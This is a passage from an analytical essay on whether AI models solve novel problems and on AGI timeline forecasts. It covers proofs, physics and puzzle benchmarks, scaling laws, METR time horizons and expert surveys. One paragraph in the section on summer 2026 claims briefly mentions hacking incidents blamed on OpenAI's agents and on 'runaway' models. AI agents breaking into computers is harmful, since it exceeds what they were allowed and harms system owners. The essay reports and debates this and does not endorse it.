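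People do worse at unfamiliar tasks, so the prediction that machines will too matters here only if they do so much worse that they can't cope with new problems at all. The prediction is also hard to disprove. Nobody has an agreed way to measure how much a problem differs from the trillions of tokens in a model's training text, so a critic can call any problem familiar once a machine has solved it. The fairest tests use problems whose answers didn't exist when developers trained the model.

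### Proofs that nobody had written

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, worked out with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. A formula estimates how many primes lie below any number *x*, and the hypothesis implies that the error never grows much faster than √*x*. Below one trillion, there are about 37.6 billion primes, and the formula is off by only about 38,000. Computers had confirmed the hypothesis in an enormous number of cases, but a proof has to cover every case.

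Alpöge's proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean community certified it the next day. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Michael Rubinstein reports that checks confirmed the result and that a later version of the proof has 76,000 lines.

Neither memorisation nor bluffing can explain the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, since there was no earlier proof to memorise and Lean rejects a proof with a gap in it. But Levent Alpöge, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is therefore excellent evidence of what a specialist and a model can do together, but weaker evidence of what the model could have done alone.

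The invariant subspace problem is better evidence on that point. When a globe spins, nearly every point on it moves, but the axis stays in place. The problem is whether something similar holds in a space with infinitely many dimensions. It holds if every bounded linear operator, a well-behaved kind of transformation, carries some part of the space into itself, not counting the whole space or the single point at its centre. On December 2, 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that constructs a counterexample, an operator for which no such part exists. According to the blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras*, an internal Anthropic model found the argument, the company's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

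Human mathematicians had still posed the question decades earlier and specified exactly what would count as an answer. The model may also have relied on techniques from the literature, as any mathematician would. If this makes both problems "close to the training data", as a defender of Marcus could say, then the phrase covers a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for 167 years, and a model limited to such problems isn't very limited.

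### Fifty unpublished problems in physics

In spring 2026, Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru, gave an AI model a problem he had solved but never published. According to Understanding AI, the model got it wrong but did better than he expected, so he and his colleagues asked other physicists for similar problems. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) describes the 50 problems they collected. An expert in the right specialty would typically need up to a day to solve each one, and experts in neighbouring fields would need much longer.

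One problem is to calculate the "Page time" of a model black hole, roughly the moment when information starts to come out. A published paper contains a similar calculation in five dimensions, but this problem is in four. A solver has to find the paper, adapt its equations and solve them numerically, taking care near points where they break down. This took Raju, who co-wrote the paper, about a day.

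Each agent got one run through the problems with web search and one without. The scores date from October 2026.

| Agent | With web search | Without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 49 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Astra's first score was lower, at nearly 90%. The researchers then gave it the human solutions to the problems it had missed and asked where it had gone wrong. Astra replied that the mistakes were in the human solutions, and the experts who had written them checked and agreed. The only problem Astra still failed was something of a trick question that no other agent solved either. Its average cost was under $3 per problem. One of the experts, Andreas Karch, a physicist at the University of Texas at Austin, now runs one of his old papers through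 Astra every day and says it has comments on nearly all of them.

These scores have some weaknesses. Rechecking the problems Astra seemed to have missed would not reveal mistakes that Astra and the human expert shared. Some contributors had used AI tools to solve their own problems, so Chandra and colleagues can't rule out that an answer leaked into a model's training data. They also graded only final answers. *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark in which models derive published results and then extend them to altered conditions, points out that a correct number doesn't show that the argument behind it is valid. The remaining failures on those tasks involve theoretical structure and missing arguments as well as algebra.

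Marcus's objection applies better to this test than to the two proofs. Many of the problems are variations on recent papers, and Chandra and colleagues call them "turn-the-crank" research. The agents also did nearly as well without the web, which suggests that the models have memorised much of the physics literature. But memorising a paper isn't enough to solve a variation on it. On the Page time problem, Gemini and GLM made the sort of mistake Marcus would expect by applying the paper's five-dimensional formulas to the four-dimensional case, but Astra and Opus didn't.

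### Deciding what to calculate

AI's skill at calculation is of limited use to Daniel Harlow, a physicist at MIT. He told Understanding AI that most of the work in his field is "figuring out what to do", and that he is about 95% done by the time he has something to calculate. He uses language models mainly to catch up on areas of physics far from his own and to look for ideas he could borrow.

Chandra and colleagues make a similar point about their own test. Its 50 problems start only after a physicist has built a theory, asked the right questions of it and turned one of them into a calculation. In their experience, agents asked to propose new problems dwell on details that people find uninteresting, and agents are also bad at giving up on a problem that is too hard and finding an easier one that is just as interesting. Chandra and colleagues admit that they can't quantify this and that other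 researchers may have had different experiences.

*Is 'vibe physics' the future?* (Chua, 2026) reports the same disagreement at the Global Physics Summit in Denver in March 2026. Matthew Schwartz of Harvard said that models were growing about tenfold a year while people were "not growing much smarter". He was judging a model's intelligence by its number of weights, which is a poor measure because a bigger model can be worse than a smaller one with better training. Matthew Ginsberg of Google DeepMind, speaking for himself, replied that asking questions is the essence of physics and "so far, 100% our domain". He also argued that language models give the consensus answer, whereas physicists are at their best when they depart from it.

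Astra's corrections are a small counterexample to Ginsberg's second claim, because each one contradicted an accepted answer that was wrong. They don't affect his first claim, since people had set the questions. Schwartz and Ginsberg also disagreed less than their speeches suggested, as both said during the session that AI might learn to ask good questions within the next decade.

Many physicists meanwhile use the models heavily for the part they do well. Edward Witten, the most cited living theorist, has credited Opus in recent papers. Juan Maldacena uses OpenAI's models for literature searches and for calculations that "in the past were maybe too long". In October a Turkish physicist said that Opus 5.5 had reproduced the core of his doctoral thesis in 10 hours, when the original had taken a year and 500 pages of hand calculation. Schwartz counted 20 sessions running on his computer during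 an interview, each with 10 to 20 agents. (Anthropic gives Schwartz free computing and OpenAI gives Karch a free subscription, so neither is a disinterested witness, though this hardly explains why so many of their colleagues do the same.)

Physicists submitted about 30% more papers on high-energy theory between January and October 2026 than in the same months of 2025. The largest annual rise in the previous two decades was 8%. Schwartz thinks many of the new papers are badly written but probably sound. The increase is evidence of faster work, but it is not yet evidence of better physics because nobody has time to read all the papers.

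Raju doesn't plan a second version of the test. He says that contributors sent the hardest problems they could and that only open research is left, which can't serve as an ordinary evaluation because nobody has the answers. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) is meant to get around this by using 82 unsolved problems from mathematics and theoretical physics. People still chose the problems, picking ones for which the decisive steps of a proposed solution would be fairly easy to check.

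### Games without instructions

Training data includes many physics papers, but François Chollet, an AI researcher, designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to depend as little as possible on anything a model could have read. In the latest version, ARC-AGI-3, a player gets a simple game without instructions and must work out the rules, the goal and a plan. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people with no preparation solved all 135 games when the test came out in March 2026, while every leading model scored below 1%.

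The scoring makes that gap look wider than it was. For each level, the score is

min(1, (human actions / AI actions)²)

where the human figure comes from the second best of ten first-time players. A model that finishes a level in 30 moves when the person needed 10 gets 11%, not 33%. A score below 1% can therefore include levels that a model solved very slowly.

Still, the models often misunderstood the games completely. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes an analysis of 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Both models repeatedly mistook unfamiliar games for famous ones such as Tetris or Frogger, a clear example of the reliance on training data that critics describe. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout, which has bricks and a paddle. In another game, Opus 4.7 worked out that one action turned a bucket and another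 poured paint, but never combined the two to copy the target picture.

The scores then rose very quickly.

| Date (2026) | Model | Standard set-up | Developer's set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September 3 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December 4 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
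| December 4 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December 4 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

The December scores come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. Each model runs inside a harness, the software that passes it the game's state and carries out its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that under the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes. The developer's harness also keeps the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

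So a 30-point difference between two scores for the same model depends largely on what the model can remember. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet says that a harness built for the test is unfair, but that general settings available to every customer are acceptable. That seems right, since human players can remember their reasoning from one move to the next. Scores from a harness built for the test can certainly mislead. With a harness written by hand for one game, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game, but it scored zero with the same harness on a game it hadn't seen.

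ARC Prize also says that Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. That figure calls for some caution, because Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that ARC Prize revised five of its measurements after publishing them.

A more serious doubt is whether the models improved at unfamiliar games in general or only at games like these. Developers could practise on the format after it became public in March. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares Opus 5's score with its result on Witness, a set of puzzle games that researcher Guanghan Ning keeps private. Opus 5 improved much less on Witness. In a game with common mechanics, it wrote out the hidden rules before its first move, but in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Ning says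 this pattern fits training on games of the same genre, though the test can't show what Anthropic trained on.

This is the best evidence from 2026 for Marcus and Mitchell's objection. It dates from July and concerns a model that Astra overtook in September, so testing the December models on Witness would be more useful than another point on ARC-AGI-3.

*When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) compared models with five French speakers on French quiz questions. On the six topics that were hardest for the models, people did gradually worse as the questions went from beginner to expert, while the models stayed close to random guessing even on the beginner questions. The results suggest that the models' difficulty depends on how much their training text contains about a topic. This is a real difference from people, but the quiz tests recall more than the ability to handle new problems, since nobody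 can reason their way to the winner of an old television contest.

### Counting coffee mugs

The other kind of evidence for the sceptics comes from familiar, easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which Google DeepMind released on November 24, has 544 such questions in groups of four. Each group has an original question and three close variants. The questions include how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and what colour the third letter of each word in a neon sign is.

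*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the exam's questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right on repeated tries and across variants of the questions, they averaged 85.8%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. For most uses, the consistency score matters more. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it has a 0.97⁴ ≈ 89% chance of answering four questions without a mistake, but only a 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 5% chance of completing a job of 100 such steps, unless it or somebody else catches the errors.

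All five models solved every group of questions on at least some tries, so when they fail, it is mostly because they don't use an ability they have. The exception is sight. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across the 18 models in the study, and extra reasoning time helped much less with pictures than with text. This makes sense because reasoning can correct a bad inference but can't recover a detail the model missed in the picture.

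The exam overstates how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models from the spring of 2026 had got it wrong at least once in four attempts. People would also make occasional mistakes if they had to count mugs all day. *HumanSightBench* (2026), another test of machine vision, found in a pilot that many apparent errors came from unclear wording in the questions.

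A system that helps to prove the Riemann hypothesis but miscounts mugs is very unlike a person. Marcus and OpenAI's Greg Brockman agree on this. Earlier in 2026 Brockman called the technology "very jagged", superhuman at many tasks but still struggling with some very basic ones. The two disagree about whether the weak spots come from a fault in the design or are separate problems to fix.

### Paid jobs and housework

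A proof is one long task with a definite end, but most paid work isn't like that. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, with people judging whether a reasonable client would accept the results. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on only 2.5% of the projects, although the same agents were doing very well on ordinary benchmarks. That figure is more than a year old and may be higher now. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 went from under 1% to over 80% in less time than that, but success on freelance projects may not have risen as fast.

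Measurements of housework are about a year old. In late 2025, the winning entry in Stanford's BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest with 50 long household chores, earned 26% of the available points, including partial credit for unfinished chores. The robots and houses were simulated, so nothing real could break and developers could run as many attempts as their computers allowed, neither of which is true in a real kitchen. A robot has to find a mug before it can wash it, so the weakness in vision that Kelly and colleagues measured probably matters more for housework than for any office job.

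As with the pipe repair, neither result separates thinking from the rest of the job very well. An agent can fail a freelance project because it can't open the client's file format, and a robot can fail to load a dishwasher because its gripper is clumsy.

### A summer of claims

*Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype*, by Gebru and Bender (*MIT Technology Review*, September 22, 2026), argues that independent experts keep finding less in AI companies' announcements than the companies and the press do. OpenAI said that Astra had solved mathematical problems on which no one had made progress for at least ten years. Mathematicians were stunned at first but later concluded that the results were less new than they had seemed. Gebru and Bender also cite Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, who accused OpenAI of using other people's work without proper credit. OpenAI denied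 having seen Buckmaster's unpublished work, Live Science reported that month.

If Buckmaster is right that people supplied the central idea, the Navier–Stokes proof is weaker evidence of originality than it first appeared, but it would still be evidence that AI agents can carry a hard idea through to a complete proof. Gebru and Bender attribute the summer's hacking incidents to OpenAI's failure to follow basic security practice. They object to talk of "runaway" models because it shifts responsibility from the company to its product. The objection is fair, but OpenAI's agents could still be good at breaking into computers even if the company was negligent.

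They wrote before the physics results of October, the Riemann proof of November and the invariant subspace paper of December. Their doubts about novelty are harder to apply to these results. The Riemann proof may draw on many earlier ideas, but mathematicians won't discover an earlier proof of the 1859 conjecture that nobody had noticed.

Their explanation of why companies concentrate on mathematics and programming has held up much better. They argue that it is partly because people regard these as the peak of human intelligence, which makes for good advertising, and partly because a computer can check the answers. Developers can then tune a model on huge numbers of problems without paying people to look at each output. A computer can check the result in every success described in this section. Lean checks proofs, Raju's problems have numerical answers, and ARC-AGI-3 registers when the player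 has won a game.

### One cause or several

Language models can solve really new problems, despite claims that they can't, at least when someone can state the problem precisely and check the answer. The milder claim, that their performance is uneven and depends on their training in ways that people's doesn't, still holds. Marcus attributes the remaining failures to one structural fault, but they don't seem to share an explanation.

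Distance from the training data would explain the trivia results and Opus 5's trouble with unusual combinations of rules. It doesn't explain the failure with the mugs, because photographs of coffee mugs are very common online. A shortage of checkable answers doesn't explain it either, because a developer can generate a million pictures of mugs with a known number steaming. If practice is all that's missing, this weakness should soon disappear.

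Memory looks like a separate problem. Models do far better at the same games when they keep their reasoning from one move to the next. Alexis Fox and co-authors, who won ARC Prize's 2026 award for research papers, gave a model a complete record of what it had seen and done, and let it search that record with code. This helps within a single game, but it may not replace what a bookkeeper learns in a year at the same firm.

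The lack of a quick check seems to matter most in choosing good problems. The ARC Prize Foundation plans to test a similar ability in ARC-AGI-4, due in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas instead of new uses of old ones. A puzzle that takes invention to solve can still have a right answer, but it may take decades to learn whether a research question was worth asking. Chandra and colleagues note that physicists are far from agreeing on which problems are interesting, so it isn't obvious what a developer would reward.

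## What forecasters predict, and why the professions differ

People who predict when AGI will arrive mostly use one of two methods. Some measure how fast machines have improved and extend the trend. Others list what machines still can't do and guess how long researchers will need to close those gaps. The two methods can produce very different dates from the same facts.

### A power law for prediction

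The best-known trend comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who led the work, both trained as physicists and later helped to found Anthropic. Their team trained language models with anything from 768 weights to 1.5 billion, and recorded each model's average prediction penalty (the −log *p* that training minimises) on new text. Researchers call this average the loss. When training text was plentiful, the loss L depended on the number of weights N like this:

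L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

Multiplying the number of weights by ten therefore reduces the loss to 10^(−0.076), or about 84%, of its previous value. For example, a model with a loss of 3 (a perplexity of about 20) would then have a loss of about 2.5 and a perplexity of about 12.

On this curve, halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many weights. The exponent for computing power is smaller, at 0.050, so halving the loss that way takes a million times as much computing. But the curve was very regular. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of it levelling off, though they said it eventually must. Details such as the number of layers hardly affected the loss.

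Developers could use the law to estimate how well a large model would predict text before paying to train it, but not which tasks the model would be able to do. The loss is an average over all tokens, so predicting "of" counts as much as predicting the last digit of a sum. Suppose a task needs a 100-token answer with every token correct. If the model's average loss on those tokens is 0.05, it has an e^(−5) ≈ 0.7% chance of writing the whole answer. If the loss falls to 0.005, the chance is 61%. A smooth decline in loss can therefore make an ability seem to appear suddenly, and nobody could have predicted when it would appear from the loss curve for ordinary web pages.

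### Longer and longer tasks

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, timed human experts on software tasks and gave the same tasks to AI agents. It then estimated an agent's 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that the agent completes half the time. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, this horizon has doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the doubling time at 196 days overall and 131 days since 2023.

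Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists some of the estimates:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 7.4 doublings from 12 hours. At 131 days per doubling, agents would complete year-long software tasks half the time by autumn 2028. At 196 days, they would reach that point by early 2030. The 12-hour starting point is also uncertain. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, which spreads the earlier date from late 2027 to spring 2029.

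Interpreting such a date is much harder. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say they don't know which time horizon would make an AI company prefer its AI to its human programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Their group, the AI Futures Project, relied on METR's trend for its forecasts, but they now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies.

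METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that a computer can score all of them, that none involves working with other agents, and that mistakes carry a penalty in only a few. He also objects that METR's human times come from a very small and biased sample. Lee adds that in a real workplace it may be unclear what needs doing, and people may disagree about whether it was done well.

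The strongest evidence against extending this trend comes from work inside AI companies. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published in November 2026, presents data from OpenAI and Google showing that agents handle much shorter tasks than the benchmark suggests. The length of tasks that agents at OpenAI complete with 80% success also grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend predict. These data depend partly on which jobs employees choose to give an agent, but they bear more directly on the question than any set of test problems. They are a reason to expect slower progress, but not evidence that it has stopped.

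### Two years of progress in one

In November 2026 METR published an estimate that points the other way. Anthropic had let METR's researchers examine internal data and interview staff for 11 weeks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that they concluded the company's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

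METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, and attributed roughly 80% of it to the use of AI in Anthropic's research. So Anthropic's staff were using AI to find better methods, not just moving faster along Kaplan's curve by buying more chips. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that humans still directed the research, and that METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

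In informal polls, employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered these answers very weak evidence. Even if the employees were right, a company can't make progress 12 times as fast when its experiments still have to wait for computers.

METR's own figure also has weaknesses. The index behind it covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and the earlier pace may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which McCandlish defended the redactions. He said the details could help others go faster, but accepted that outsiders would find it harder to check the work.

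If AI keeps speeding up AI research, a forecast that extends the old trend will give too late a date. But the speed-up may be limited to work that a computer can check, in which case we can infer little from it about when machines will calm frightened patients or choose good research questions.

### Counting what is missing

In a 2022 essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, Marcus objected that scaling laws are observations, not laws of nature like gravity, and might not hold forever. This is true, and Kaplan and colleagues had already said that their own curve must end, but the objection isn't a forecast. Moore's law is also only an observation, that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and it held for decades.

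Forecasters who think machines still need new breakthroughs to match humans have to estimate how many are missing and how fast people make them before they can predict a date. Suppose the breakthroughs come at random, once a decade on average, and each depends on the one before. The chance of having them all within ten years is 63% (1 − 1/e) if one is missing, 26% if two are, and 8% if three are. Nobody has a reliable way to count the missing breakthroughs. Deutsch thinks a single idea may be enough, while Marcus wants world models and explicit symbols.

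Extending a trend doesn't avoid this problem. METR's trend includes the switch to "reasoning" models such as o1, which developers trained in a new way, so anyone who extends it assumes researchers will keep having such ideas at about the same rate. A sceptic who lists today's gaps without considering how quickly people have filled earlier ones makes the opposite assumption.

### A gap of sixty-nine years

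Surveys ask experts for their forecasts, whatever method the experts used to reach them. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. One group was asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. Another group was asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116.

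Those answers can't both be right. An occupation consists of tasks, so once machines can do every task, they can do every occupation. For any year *t*, then,

P(all occupations by *t*) ≥ P(every task by *t*)

and the date for occupations should be the same or earlier. Instead it was 69 years later. Both questions told people to ignore whether anyone would actually use the machines, and to leave out jobs such as jury service that call for a human being.

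Grace and colleagues don't know why the forecasts for tasks and occupations differ. People may picture physical work when they think about occupations but not when they think about tasks. Those asked about occupations had also just considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers one at a time, and concrete cases may make automation look harder. Only those asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

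The gap casts doubt on both dates. Either thinking about real jobs brings out what researchers really expect, and 2047 is much too early, or it makes them misread the question, and 2116 is much too late. The survey can't show which is true, so anyone who quotes only one date is choosing a question wording as much as reporting an opinion. Most people quote the earlier date, according to AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, which recommends combining the two. Combining them makes cherry-picking harder, but averaging two inconsistent answers doesn't reveal what researchers believe.

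Smaller changes in wording mattered too. Researchers asked for the year when the chance of machines doing every task would reach 50% gave answers that were, on average, 17 years away. Those asked for probabilities for fixed years gave answers that implied 34 years.

### Newer surveys

Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes a fourth round of Grace's series. The researchers answered in December 2024, but the results came out only in September 2026. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* covers a larger poll by University College London. Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, gives the result of a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports a small poll by the news site Cybernews.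 The most careful recent question is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which gives the latest results from a standing panel of experts.

| Survey | When people answered | Respondents | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace series, fourth round | December 2024 | 1,580 AI researchers | When will machines do every task better and more cheaply? | Even odds by 2042 |
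| Same | December 2024 | Same survey | When will they be able to do every occupation? | Even odds by 2098 |
| University College London | Summer 2024 | 4,260 AI researchers | Will AI research inevitably lead to AGI? | 51% yes, 24% no |
| AAAI | Published March 2025 | 475 AI researchers | Will scaling up current approaches achieve AGI? | 76% "unlikely" or "very unlikely" |
| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | Panel of AI experts | Will most of the panel agree before 2100 that AGI exists? | 80% chance; if so, median year 2050 |
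| Cybernews | October 2026 | 103 AI researchers | When will AGI exist? | 22% already, 24% within two years, 4% never |

The results from University College London and the AAAI are compatible, because the first poll asked about AI research in general and the second about present methods. A researcher can think that AGI is inevitable but that making today's systems bigger won't produce it. Hardly anyone in the Cybernews poll thought AGI was impossible, but 52% said it would take a fundamental breakthrough.

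Among the people Cybernews surveyed, believing that AGI needs a breakthrough didn't always mean expecting a long wait. Two thirds said that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years. If everyone answered both questions, at least 18% must think both that it needs a breakthrough and that it is here or nearly here. These percentages are rough because there were only 103 respondents.

The Forecasting Research Institute's median year of 2050 is conditional on most of the panel eventually agreeing that AGI exists. The typical expert gave that only an 80% chance of happening before 2100. Multiplying this by the 50% chance implied by the median gives about a 40% chance by 2050, and the chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate, since different experts may have given the median answers to the two questions. The definition is also demanding, requiring a system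 to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a person. Because most of the panel must agree that AGI exists, a long argument about the word could delay the date even if a system that met the definition were already in use.

None of these samples represents everyone who knows about AI. Only about 10% of the people invited to the fourth round of Grace's series replied, and its authors think it underrepresents staff at the leading AI companies, who now publish less. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may also overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about what their field can do.

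### How the forecasts have done

In 2023 Grace and colleagues also asked researchers about separate tasks. The researchers estimated that a machine would be able to install the wiring in a new house in 17 years and solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in 27. OpenAI's agents produced the Navier–Stokes proof three years after the survey, more than two decades earlier than the researchers expected and probably before any machine could wire a house.

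Experts' forecasts in 2025 were closer, but they still underestimated the speed of progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the typical member of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help solve one, by 2040. This happened about a year after they answered. In spring 2026 the same panel expected the best model to reach an 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours on METR's tasks by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

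Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared various groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders slightly overestimated it, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months. Todd underestimated progress in his own forecasts too.

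Some trend forecasters have predicted faster progress than occurred. In early 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which machines could surpass human cognitive performance by 2027. In February 2026 its authors judged that progress had been about two thirds as fast as they had expected and moved their dates to between 2029 and 2032, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). By August, Lifland and colleagues had moved their forecasts slightly earlier.

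This record is a reason to distrust forecasts of late dates for proofs and programs. It is a weaker reason to distrust them for other tasks, because the forecasts that were too late were mostly for tasks whose results a computer can check.

Two of DeepMind's founders expect AGI much sooner than the panel does. *The Free Press Journal* reported in October 2026 that Hassabis expects it within two to three years and is "updating nearer and nearer". A month later, according to Digg, Shane Legg gave "Minimal AGI" a better than even chance before 2028, provisionally 65%. Legg was already giving dates around 2028 in a blog post at the end of 2011, so he isn't following a fashion. But both men work for a company that is trying to build AGI, and "Minimal" suggests a lower bar than the panel's. If Todd's correction for company leaders also applied to longer forecasts, which he didn't test, Hassabis's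 two to three years would become two to nine.

### Looking for the physicists and the linguists

None of these surveys reports separate results for physicists and linguists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) report groups its experts into computer scientists, people in industry, economists and staff of policy think tanks. Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?* describes a comparison by Ezra Karger and colleagues, who gave economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and the public the same three scenarios for 2030. The groups gave fairly similar answers, but people within each group disagreed a great deal. If the same is true of physicists and linguists, we could infer little about someone's forecast from their profession.

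The nearest thing to a poll of linguists is a survey of researchers in natural language processing, or NLP, the part of computer science that deals with language. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2023), in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, report the answers of 327 active researchers from May and June 2022, before ChatGPT. Among those who took a side:

- 17% agreed that scaling up existing techniques could solve practically any important problem in NLP.
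- 50% thought that some important problems would require explicit representations of linguistic structure, and 51% that some would require strong built-in biases designed by experts, such as a universal grammar.
- 57% saw recent large-scale models as significant steps toward AGI.

At least some respondents must therefore have thought that the field was moving toward AGI and that scale alone wouldn't be enough. That is close to Marcus's view that the goal is reachable by another route, and unlike the caricature of the linguist who thinks machines are getting nowhere. However, the survey is old and covers about 5% of the people it was meant for. Most of them build language technology rather than study language.

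Michael and colleagues also asked researchers to guess how their peers would answer. On average they guessed that 47% would believe in scaling, nearly three times the true figure. If researchers can be so wrong about their own field, general impressions of what physicists or linguists think deserve little trust. Those impressions probably come from the few who write essays and appear on stage, several of whom don't fit the labels.

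### Why the professions might differ

Suppose that a good poll did find physicists more optimistic. There are several possible explanations, all of them hypotheses.

One possible explanation is training. Physicists learn to ask what the laws of nature allow, and to look for simple curves, such as Kaplan's law, that hold over many orders of magnitude whatever the details. Linguists spend years studying particular abilities, such as knowing that "Who did you say that loves Sue?" is wrong, so they get used to looking for the case where a seemingly fluent system fails. This would explain why physicists extend trends while linguists list what machines still lack. But Deutsch and Carroll had the same kind of training as Kaplan and reached different conclusions, so training can't be the full explanation.

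The difference could also come from who joins AI companies. Kaplan, McCandlish and Dario Amodei, another physicist by training, studied scaling at OpenAI before founding Anthropic. Physicists who doubted that scaling would work had less reason to make such a move, and fewer reporters ask them about AGI. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers and found those in universities more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading AI companies. The sample is small, and the interviews can't show whether company researchers believed in such growth before they joined, came to believe in it afterwards, or had seen better models than the public had. If selection explains the difference between the professions, physicists who stayed in universities should be no more optimistic than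 linguists who did.

Or the two groups may be answering different questions. A physicist who hears "match humans" may think of a machine that produces the same results, while a linguist may think of one that produces them in the same way. I find this the most plausible of the three explanations, because wording can change forecasts a great deal. In Grace's 2023 survey, researchers with first degrees from Asia expected machines to do every task 11 years earlier than the others did, while changing "tasks" to "occupations" moved the date by 69 years. To measure a real difference between physicists and linguists, a pollster would have to give both groups the same precise definition and check that they understood it in the same way.

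## Tests and wagers that could settle the question

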